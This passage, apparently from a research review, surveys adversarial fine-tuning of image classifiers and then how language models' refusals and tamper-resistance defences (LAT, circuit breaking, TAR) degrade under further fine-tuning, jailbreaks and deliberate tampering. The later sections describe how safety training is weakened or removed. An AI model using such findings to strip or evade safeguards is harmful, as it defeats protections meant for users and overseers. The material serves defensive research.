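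Small updates can fail because they may do too little to limit how far an attack moves the features. Training only a linear head, for example, just changes how much each feature counts. Suppose two classes sit at +1 and −1 on each of two features. If an attack can shift the first feature by 3 but the second by only 0.2, adversarial training can teach the head to rely on the second. If the attack can shift both by 3, every linear head fails. LoRA, adapters and prompts do alter the features, but apparently not enough to make an ordinary encoder robust on Caltech256.

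Limited capacity is only part of the explanation, though. LoRA came within three points of full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy on Caltech256 was only 1.01%. The Caltech256 model failed to learn the task at all, rather than trading accuracy for robustness.

Pre-training on more data did not help in these tests. Full adversarial fine-tuning of a CLIP encoder gave 45.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, both lower than the ordinary ImageNet network's results.

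### Training the head first

Even a robust encoder usually gets a head with random weights. If W is the head's weight matrix, p the model's probabilities and e_y the correct answer written as a vector of zeros with a single one, then the gradient that reaches the features is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = W^{\top}(p - e_y)$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the head's weights W are random, so the first updates change the features in more or less arbitrary directions. These updates may damage robust features before the head has learned to use them.

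Hua and colleagues therefore propose robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust encoder and train the head on adversarial examples of the new task.
2. Starting from that head, adversarially fine-tune the whole model or a small set of weights, often with a lower learning rate.

The table gives results for full fine-tuning of a robust Swin-B. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

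| Task | Head only | Full, random head | Full, trained head (RoLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16%, 37.30% | 93.02%, 59.12% | 94.18%, 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65%, 25.46% | 74.36%, 35.62% | 76.25%, 37.38% |
| Caltech256 | 81.79%, 54.47% | 77.35%, 49.13% | 83.78%, 55.42% |
| CUB200 | 69.88%, 24.56% | 70.83%, 31.55% | 74.28%, 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55%, 45.45% | 65.85%, 24.79% | 91.55%, 45.57% |

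RoLI improved clean and robust accuracy on every task, but the gains varied widely. The largest was 20.8 points, on dogs, and almost all of it came from the first stage. The second stage, full fine-tuning, left clean accuracy unchanged and added 0.12 points of robust accuracy. The benefit came from preserving what the encoder had learned from similar photos in ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the second stage produced most of the gain, and the trained head added less than two points.

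With adapters, LoRA or bias tuning, the average gain in robust accuracy was only about one point, and all three lost robustness on CUB200. Training the head on clean images in the first stage takes less compute. With full fine-tuning, this version reached 52.85% on Caltech256 and achieved more than half of RoLI's improvement over a random head.

Hua and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when training only the head would be enough. Across five datasets, adversarial training of the head tended to beat adversarial fine-tuning of the whole model when ordinary training of the head came close to, or beat, ordinary full fine-tuning (correlation 0.896). A developer could run the two ordinary versions first, which takes little compute. However, the researchers got their data points by pairing 51 models with one another, so the points are not independent and provide weaker evidence than the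 same number of independent points would.

The perturbation budget used in pre-training also limits how much robustness the head can inherit from the encoder. The head-only model's encoder had trained against attacks of only 4/255. On dogs, this model scored 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, the best of the six methods with a random starting head, but at 8/255 it scored 30.9%, below four of the other five.

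### Keeping the normalisation statistics

In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to preserve a different part of the robust network. They first tested Shafahi and colleagues' feature penalty during adversarial fine-tuning, as well as a method that continues to train on ImageNet images alongside the new task. Neither improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech256, both raised clean accuracy slightly and lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspected these constraints were too strong for the model to learn the new task well.

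Their own method keeps only the averages in the batch normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales a value h as

$$\tilde h = \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. TWINS runs two copies of the network, which share all their weights outside these layers. The adaptive copy uses the current batch's μ and σ, as in ordinary training, and the frozen copy uses those from adversarial pre-training. Each step computes attacks on the adaptive copy, gives half of the attacked images to each copy and adds the two losses. After training, the developer keeps only the adaptive copy, so the finished model is no larger or slower.

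The old statistics describe the range of values for which the robust weights were trained, so the frozen copy pushes the shared weights to keep working in that range. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced the old statistics with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both clean and robust accuracy fell, although the method still beat plain adversarial fine-tuning on some datasets.

That remaining advantage probably comes from the gradients. With batch statistics, doubling a layer's weights w doubles both h and σ and leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is then half as large:

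$$\|\nabla_w L\| \propto \frac{1}{\|w\|}$$

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks w, which increases the gradient and its noise. When σ is fixed, shrinking w no longer has this effect. Liu and colleagues measured larger gradients with relatively less noise in most epochs. The model also lost less robustness late in training. On CIFAR-10, the gap between its best and final robust accuracy shrank from 2.43 to 0.83 points.

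TWINS improved robustness only modestly. Across five datasets, it raised average clean accuracy by 2.18 points and average accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 1.21 points. Accuracy under attack rose most on CIFAR-100, from 23.47% to 26.73%, and fell by less than half a point on both Caltech256 and CUB200.

Hua and colleagues report a large lead for RoLI over TWINS, but much of it comes from the network, since they used a Swin transformer and TWINS used a ResNet-50. The same Swin with a randomly initialized head and no special method averaged 40.04% accuracy under PGD, already above the 36.41% of TWINS.

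Liu and colleagues also measured plain adversarial fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 from three starting points. The table gives accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255.

| Starting weights | Caltech256 | CUB200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.78% | 3.73% | 3.59% |
| Ordinary pre-training | 39.86% | 19.68% | 13.32% |
| Adversarial pre-training | 48.37% | 26.60% | 19.80% |

Robust pre-training was best on every task in the table, but ordinary pre-training gave between 49% and 70% of the total gain over random weights. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that robust pre-training is "indispensable to downstream robustness".

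### Raising the budget on a schedule

Ngnawé and colleagues studied why adversarial fine-tuning often fails when the network was pre-trained without adversarial training. They fine-tuned six such networks on five datasets for 50 epochs. With a fixed perturbation budget of only 1/255, clean accuracy was up to 14% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. At larger budgets, clean accuracy sometimes fell below 5%. They call this loss of clean accuracy "suboptimal transfer".

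The failing models began to learn late. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rose from the first epoch. In adversarial training at a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, it began to rise around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on a car dataset and after epoch 30 on an aircraft dataset. The correlation between longer delays and lower final accuracy was above 90%. The delay leaves less time for learning, but Ngnawé and colleagues do not claim that it is the only cause of the lower accuracy.

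Their remedy starts with ordinary fine-tuning and introduces the attack gradually. At epoch t, the budget is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_{goal} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_{goal} & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a goal of 8/255, the budget at epoch 20 is 8/25 of the goal, or about 2.6/255. They chose these values from one difficult case, Swin on aircraft, and used them everywhere. They tuned the learning rate for the fixed budget and not for the schedule, which if anything favoured the fixed budget.

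Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Ordinary network and task | Budget | Fixed budget | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft | 4/255 | 7.70%, 4.80% | 73.80%, 32.00% |
| Swin, Caltech256 | 4/255 | 79.97%, 57.16% | 85.43%, 56.39% |
| Swin, dogs | 4/255 | 61.89%, 26.89% | 72.70%, 24.32% |
| Swin, aircraft | 8/255 | 4.20%, 2.70% | 69.20%, 22.40% |
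| Swin, Caltech256 | 8/255 | 68.87%, 38.10% | 80.27%, 38.67% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, cars | 8/255 | 1.30%, 1.10% | 90.00%, 55.20% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy in all 60 combinations of network, task and budget. It also raised robust accuracy where training with a fixed budget had failed, but elsewhere robust accuracy stayed about the same or fell by up to five points. In four further tests, AutoAttack lowered the scheduled models' robust accuracy by no more than 1.2 points, so weak attacks do not explain the gains.

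The paper's preferred measure, expected robustness, is the average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the goal:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{goal}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{goal}} \mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

The schedule also improved this measure in all 60 combinations. For Swin on dogs at 4/255, for example, the measure rose from 44.17% to 48.50%, although robust accuracy fell. The measure suits systems that receive images altered by varying amounts. Ordinary robust accuracy is more relevant when an attacker always uses the full budget.

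The perturbation budget has to increase gradually. Switching from zero to the full 4/255 at epoch 12 left Swin with 1.9% clean accuracy on cars. Drawing the budget at random in each epoch, somewhat like the 2016 ImageNet method, also worked poorly on hard tasks, because large budgets could come up early. The published settings are not the best possible. On cars at 4/255, T₁ = 5 and T₂ = 25 raised robust accuracy to 48.6%, from 43.2% with the standard schedule, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

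The schedule apparently works because a model that already separates the classes learns to resist attacks more easily than one that must learn both at once. The loss curves show that, at a fixed budget, the model made little progress on attacked images for about 20 epochs, and its clean loss stayed almost as high as its adversarial loss. With the schedule, the clean loss fell first while the adversarial loss rose. The adversarial loss then fell as the budget grew, with little increase in the clean loss.

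The low robust accuracy that Hua and colleagues measured for CLIP was due more to the training method than to any lack of useful features in CLIP. Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of CLIP transformer on Caltech256 at 8/255. With a fixed budget they got 7.29% robust accuracy, close to the 5.29% that Hua and colleagues got. With the schedule they got 33.70%, not far below the 36.68% that Hua and colleagues measured for a robust ImageNet ViT with a random head.

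Starting from a robust network still helped in most direct comparisons. On aircraft at 8/255, an ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule reached 75.0% clean and 28.8% robust accuracy, while a robust ConvNeXt with a fixed budget reached 74.7% and 48.0%. On cars at 4/255, however, the CLIP ConvNeXt with the schedule reached 74.1% robust accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the robust ConvNeXt. The schedule may be a poor choice for a robust network, since on aircraft it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's accuracy under attack from 48.0% to 36.5%.

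### Which starting network to choose

*A Guide to Robust Generalization*, the broadest comparison of starting networks, is more favourable to ordinary pre-training. It covers 40 pre-trained networks, six datasets and 1,440 training configurations, all with a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255 during fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, convolutional networks with ordinary supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best. After only five epochs, or when only the head was trained, robust pre-training clearly did best.

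This agrees with the delay that Ngnawé and colleagues found, since an ordinary network needs time to become robust. But the ranking averages accuracy on clean images, three types of attack and common corruptions such as blur, so the top-ranked network may not be the best against per-pixel attacks. Only five of the 40 networks were robust, and all five had trained on the smaller version of ImageNet.

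*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* points out that adversarial training of CLIP and similar models from scratch on the original data would take too much compute. Researchers therefore rely on adversarial fine-tuning, as in TeCoA and FARE. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that robustness on other datasets improves significantly if adversarial fine-tuning keeps CLIP's original training objective instead of the usual classification loss.

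### Single-step attacks during fine-tuning

Most of the time in adversarial fine-tuning is spent computing the attacks. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* reports training times for a Swin-B on Caltech256. Full fine-tuning took 2.26 hours on clean images and 13.50 hours with seven-step PGD. Training only the head took 0.71 hours on clean images and 11.98 hours with PGD. Updating fewer weights saves little time with PGD because every attack step still passes through the whole network.

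FGSM cut the time for full fine-tuning to 3.9 hours, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of resistance to PGD. The study tested for this with robust networks that had been trained with a budget of 4/255. The table gives peak accuracy on Caltech256 under 10-step PGD, with each network tested at the same budget used to fine-tune it.

| Budget | All weights, PGD | All weights, FGSM | Head only, PGD | Head only, FGSM |
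|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 64.52% | 63.64% | 71.41% | 71.30% |
| 8/255 | 50.24% | 50.13% | 53.43% | 52.21% |
| 16/255 | 34.45% | 24.45% | 31.07% | 27.23% |
| 24/255 | 2.94% | 9.10% | 17.84% | 11.94% |

At the usual perturbation budgets, FGSM was almost as good as PGD. Across five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning the Swin, its robust accuracy was on average 0.39 points lower than PGD's at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255. The gaps were similarly small in AutoAttack tests on the dogs and flowers datasets. Random starts and GradAlign, which help when training from scratch, did not improve results here.

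Full fine-tuning began to overfit at a perturbation size of 12/255, adapters at 16/255 and bias tuning at 24/255. Training the head alone did not collapse even at 32/255. The study suggests that limiting which weights can change keeps the model away from the degenerate minimum. This explanation is most plausible for a linear head, which cannot add the sharp curvature near an image that causes a single-step attack to fail.

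Peak accuracy makes FGSM look safer than it is, because it comes from the best epoch and leaves out any later collapse. At 12/255, FGSM's peak was only 3.2 points below PGD's, but the model then overfitted. A developer who uses FGSM therefore needs to test the model against PGD attacks during training.

The stability may also depend on starting from a robust network. When Davchev and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of an ordinary network with FGSM at 8/256, it scored 78.4% under FGSM and 1.8% under PGD. Starting from a network pre-trained with FGSM gave 72.3% and 1.5%. Those networks were small ResNets and the later ones were transformers, so the starting point is not the only difference. Still, the 2025 results don't show that FGSM fine-tuning is stable when it starts from an ordinary network.

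FGSM also reduces RoLI's training time. On dogs at 8/255, using PGD in both stages took 749 minutes and gave 36.56% robust accuracy, while using FGSM in both stages took 182 minutes and gave 35.34%.

### Costs and results side by side

All results below use a budget of 8/255 in both fine-tuning and testing, and fine-tuning updated the whole network. The last column is attack steps times epochs, which is roughly the total number of attack steps per training image. It excludes pre-training and the search for good settings. Only rows with the same letter are directly comparable.

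| Group | Study and task | Start | Method | Clean | Robust | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hendrycks and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random weights | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 1,000 |
| A | The same | Robust | PGD | 87.1% | 57.4% | 50 |
| B | Liu and colleagues, Caltech256 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | PGD | 64.66% | 39.86% | 600 |
| B | The same | Robust ResNet-50 | PGD | 75.90% | 48.37% | 600 |
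| B | The same | Robust ResNet-50 | TWINS | 76.86% | 48.40% | 600 |
| C | Hua and colleagues, Caltech256 | Ordinary Swin-B | PGD | 62.71% | 34.77% | 280 |
| C | The same | Robust Swin-B | PGD | 77.35% | 49.13% | 280 |
| C | The same | Robust Swin-B | RoLI | 83.78% | 55.42% | 560 |
| D | Ngnawé and colleagues, Caltech256 | Ordinary Swin-B | PGD, fixed budget | 68.87% | 38.10% | 350 |
| D | The same | Ordinary Swin-B | PGD, schedule | 80.27% | 38.67% | 266 |
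| E | *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Caltech256 | Robust Swin-B | PGD | 76.33% | 50.24% | 280 |
| E | The same | Robust Swin-B | FGSM | 77.87% | 50.13% | 40 |

Groups B to E share a dataset but differ in architecture, tuning or the attack used for testing, so a gap of a few points between groups means little. Models fine-tuned from robust networks lead by more than that. On Caltech256, they all scored at least 48%, while no model fine-tuned from an ordinary network reached 40%. The schedule closed most of the gap in clean accuracy but almost none of the gap in robustness.

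Fine-tuning needs fewer attack steps when it starts from a robust network, but only developers who can download a suitable network get this saving. Hendrycks and colleagues needed 50 attack steps per CIFAR-10 image instead of 1,000, but they first had to adversarially train a network on all of ImageNet.

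## Language models: robustness and refusals after further fine-tuning

Ordinary full fine-tuning usually removed most of the robustness that image classifiers had gained from adversarial pre-training. Language models can also lose protective behaviour when developers fine-tune them on harmless data, but the losses are often smaller. Most of the evidence on language models concerns ordinary safety training, with very little on adversarial training.

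### What changes when the input is text

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so attacks on text classifiers usually replace them with synonyms. The allowed changes to a text x therefore form a finite set B(x). In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a film review has about 6¹⁰⁸ (roughly 10⁸⁴) allowed versions on average, and a short sentence from another dataset has about 1,800. These attacks have no agreed budget like ε, and the results depend on the list of synonyms.

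With chat models, the property at stake is often whether the model refuses harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses a common measure:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(x)) = \text{unsafe}\big]$$

H is a fixed list of harmful requests, π_θ(x) is the model's answer, and the judge is usually another language model. The measure is the share of requests that get an unsafe answer.

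Despite its name, the attack success rate (ASR) here is computed by trying each request once, as written, whereas a test of robust accuracy searches for the worst input. The closest thing to an adversarial example for a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A model can refuse every plain request on the list and still comply when jailbreaks are used.

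### Adversarial fine-tuning of text classifiers

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with ordinary pre-training, to classify text. Their baseline was adversarial fine-tuning with the loss

$$-\log q(y \mid F(x)) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid F(x))\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid F(\hat x))\big)$$

F is the encoder, q gives the label probabilities, and x̂ is the attacked text. The KL term measures how much the attack changes those probabilities. The attack during training may replace a word with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' vectors so that it can use gradients even though text is discrete.

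They argue that this training makes a model forget useful features from pre-training because attacked texts are unlike the pre-training text and adversarial fine-tuning takes more steps than ordinary fine-tuning. In their experiments, the weights moved further from their starting values as training went on, and moved further when β was larger. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because weights can move a long way without the model losing useful features. The researchers call distance between weights an imperfect proxy.

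Their remedy, robust informative fine-tuning (RIFT), encourages the new features to stay informative about the old ones. For N texts with the same label, it adds the loss

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,\,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(\hat s_i,\,t_j)}}$$

ŝᵢ denotes the new encoder's features for attacked text i, tᵢ denotes the original encoder's features for the clean text, and f scores how well two sets of features match. The model must pick the matching clean text from N candidates. With four candidates and equal scores, the loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If the correct text gets 90% of the probability, the loss falls to 0.11. All the candidates share a label, so the features must preserve other information about the text to identify the match.

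RIFT also computes its attacks without the correct label, to avoid the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet.

The table gives accuracy for BERT on IMDB (film reviews) and SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another). Genetic and PWWS are algorithms that search for words to replace with synonyms to make the model misclassify a text.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Clean | Genetic | PWWS |
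|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Ordinary | 93.1% | 38.1% | 40.7% |
| IMDB | Adversarial | 74.6% or 78.1% | 74.8% | 68.3% |
| IMDB | RIFT | 78.3% | 77.2% | 70.1% |
| SNLI | Ordinary | 89.2% | 40.1% | 19.4% |
| SNLI | Adversarial | 79.4% | 75.7% | 72.9% |
| SNLI | RIFT | 80.5% | 77.5% | 74.3% |

The paper gives two clean accuracies for the adversarial baseline on IMDB. The lower one, 74.6%, is less plausible because it would be below the baseline's accuracy under the Genetic attack. If the higher one is correct, RIFT improved clean accuracy by only 0.2 points on this task.

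Adversarial fine-tuning produced most of the robustness. It raised accuracy under attack by 18 to 60 points across both models, tasks and attacks, and RIFT added another 0.9 to 3.2 points. The gain from RIFT is better evidence of forgetting than the movement of the weights, because a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values lowered accuracy under the Genetic attack in all four combinations of model and task. Letting the candidates in RIFT's loss have different labels also removed the benefit in three of the four SNLI tests.

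These results show that adversarial fine-tuning works for text classifiers, as it does for image classifiers, but greatly reduces clean accuracy. They don't show whether robustness survives later fine-tuning, because the pre-trained models were not robust. *ROSE* (2022), another remedy applied during fine-tuning, blocks weight updates it identifies as unreliable. Its developers say it can be combined with other defences.

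### Fine-tuning a text classifier twice

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of an additional round of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned ten language models on 600 texts to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias, either directly or after a first round of fine-tuning on 12,000 texts from one of the other datasets. Both rounds used ordinary training.

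The extra round made models easier to attack, on average, in 73% of the training sequences. For GPT-2 on gender bias, accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the share of correct answers that an attack could reverse rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. The largest model in each of the three fully fine-tuned families had the smallest average increase, but there were exceptions, such as RoBERTa-large's rise from 35.5% to 47.4% on political bias, the largest relative increase in the comparison. The three models fine-tuned with LoRA gave mixed results.

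In a smaller test, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on the three tasks in succession, with or without 10% adversarial examples. After training on all three, the attack's success rate on the last task was 26.4% with the adversarial examples and 33.1% without them. On the first task, it was 25.3% with them and 21.6% without. The difference on the first task may be noise, because two tests of what was apparently the same model on the last task differed by about three percentage points. The adversarial examples were part of training throughout, so this test also does not show whether their effect would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

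### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests mainly through example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback. This ordinary safety training differs from adversarial training.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that developers can weaken a model's safety by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on popular datasets with no harmful purpose. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

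| Model | Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harmfulness rose in every case, but most answers did not get the worst score. The damage was therefore less complete than in the fully fine-tuned image classifiers, although plain requests are an easier test to pass than white-box attacks.

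Mixing 250 examples of safe answers into the Alpaca training data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples brought no further improvement (22.1%), and both rates were still well above the original 5.5%.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-2 models for particular tasks made them much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, with failure rates above 90% in several cases. Fine-tuning also often made them more sensitive to adversarial inputs on other tasks. This is closer to a test of adversarial robustness, but the models had not been adversarially trained.

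### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the Alpaca and Dolly experiments with Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning on the original datasets made both models substantially more harmful, whichever random seed they used. After four epochs on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed and the randomness in its answers.

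They also had the Llama model answer the datasets' questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This did far less damage, and one epoch on its own Dolly answers even made the model slightly safer. The damage therefore seems to come more from the new content or style of the answers than from fine-tuning itself. Shafahi and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a robust image classifier on its original task.

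The study is weaker evidence about refusals because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions without instruction tuning. If the researchers used those versions, the models may have had little safety training to lose, and some of the increase could come from the models learning to follow instructions.

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on harmless data need not reduce safety. By choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps, they cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% without making the model less useful. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during fine-tuning, which holds them closer to their original values. They tested only Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and they identified unsafe answers by keywords, a cruder method than the GPT-4 judge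 that Qi and colleagues used.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, argue from theory that there are limits to how well a model can keep its safety while gaining new abilities. In their analysis, these limits depend on how similar the safety data used in fine-tuning are to the original safety data, and on how much the new task overlaps with them. The two positions are compatible, because a trade-off can exist even if many developers lose more safety than they need to through poor settings.

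The broadest of these comparisons casts doubt on the measurements themselves. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four safety-trained chat models with LoRA and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on each task, as a developer probably would. For 1,840 unsafe requests, the table gives the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard labeled harmful.

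| Fine-tuning task | Llama-1B | Llama-8B | Qwen-4B | Qwen-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.39% | 5.11% | 27.01% | 6.80% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 11.23% | 6.93% | 8.46% | 7.03% |
| Science10k (science questions with reasoning) | 10.76% | 3.62% | 14.15% | 5.71% |
| ARC (multiple-choice science) | 10.65% | 6.51% | 48.74% | 35.76% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 17.14% | 7.78% | 5.18% | 7.10% |

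The rate rose in 11 of the 16 cases and fell in five. Only three of the increases exceeded three points, and the two largest are probably false alarms. After training on ARC, the Qwen models often answered unsafe requests with a single letter, as if they were multiple-choice questions. Llama Guard classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

The choice of test requests can also reverse the result. After training on GSM8k, Llama-8B looked safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Refusal and safety are also different measures, because a model can answer a dangerous question with a warning and no harmful details. When Llama-1B was trained on Alpaca, its harmfulness often fell over successive epochs while its compliance rose.

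Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested SafeLoRA, a defence that adjusts the weights after fine-tuning. It takes the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training, and projects LoRA's updates onto that direction when they depart from it too far. The best choice depended on the model:

| Model and task | LoRA: accuracy, harmfulness | SafeLoRA: accuracy, harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
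| Llama-8B, GSM8k | 68.46%, 6.93% | 67.78%, 3.18% |
| Llama-1B, Science10k | 55.40%, 10.76% | 47.40%, 8.27% |
| Qwen-4B, GSM8k | 72.78%, 8.46% | 79.08%, 6.94% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | 77.73%, 5.71% | 75.93%, 9.74% |

These are the most accurate SafeLoRA checkpoints. On Qwen-8B, the defence made the science model both less accurate and more harmful.

Together, the later studies support a weaker claim than the 2023 paper's title. Fine-tuning on harmless data can reduce safety, sometimes by a lot, but the amount depends on the model, the data and the training settings. A single benchmark may even show safety improving when it has declined, or the reverse.

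### Whether the safety training is lost or only suppressed

Several recent studies suggest that much of what safety training teaches remains in a model after further fine-tuning, so developers may not have to teach it all again. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that take spoken input, fine-tuning suppressed refusals but preserved the ability to detect harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* likewise attributes the loss of refusals to damage in a mechanism near the output that turns such detection into a refusal, and argues that this also explains why refusals can be recovered.

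*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* reports that the loss on harmful content keeps much the same shape after fine-tuning, regardless of the method. It concludes that safety behaviour has moved to less influential parts of the weights, and proposes a way to restore it while preserving performance on the new task.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews other explanations, including the idea that safety-trained weights lie in a "safe basin" that fine-tuning on a different goal can push them out of. This idea may describe the same change as the explanation above, but in terms of the model's weights rather than its internal processing.

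### Adversarially trained language models

Direct evidence on whether adversarial training of a language model survives harmless fine-tuning is scarce. The most relevant method is latent adversarial training (LAT), which changes the model's internal activations instead of its words:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(h(g(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

Here g stands for the layers before the change and h for those after it. Activations are continuous, so the attack can follow gradients as it does with pixels. But a limit on δ has no simple meaning in terms of words, and a permitted change may not correspond to any text a user could type.

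In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested latent adversarial training (LAT) combined with circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted topics and preserves them on other topics. They aimed to suppress a 6.9-billion-parameter model's knowledge of potentially dangerous biology. LAT attacked six layers at once, with four optimisation steps for each training step.

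The researchers then fine-tuned the protected models on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly lost its effect, with or without LAT, and the models again did well on multiple-choice questions about the suppressed topics. Models that had never learned the material, because the researchers had filtered it out of the pre-training data, did not improve on those questions after the same fine-tuning.

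The result resembles the loss of robustness in image classifiers, since training on unrelated, harmless data undid a defence that included adversarial training. But the experiment tested suppressed knowledge rather than refusals, and the models had not been trained as chat assistants. It also did not test LAT alone, so it cannot show how much protection LAT would have kept without circuit breaking.

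In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured refusals in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five defended versions of it, including one trained with LAT and one with circuit breaking. For each model, they tried 40 sets of training settings and kept the most harmful result in which general ability fell by no more than 10%. Their figures for harmless fine-tuning are therefore closer to a worst case than to what a typical developer should expect.

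After harmless fine-tuning, the undefended model averaged 0.35 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, and the version trained with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, averaged 0.26. Hossain and colleagues also tested deliberate tampering, and across all their tests they found partial improvements only from CRL and TAR, not from LAT. The harmful requests were not jailbreaks, so the results do not show whether resistance to jailbreaks survived.

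TAR applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights by simulating later fine-tuning during safety training and teaching the model to stay safe afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, described it as the first method to withstand the paper's own rigorous tests. In the 2026 comparison, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model was much less capable even before any further fine-tuning. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.
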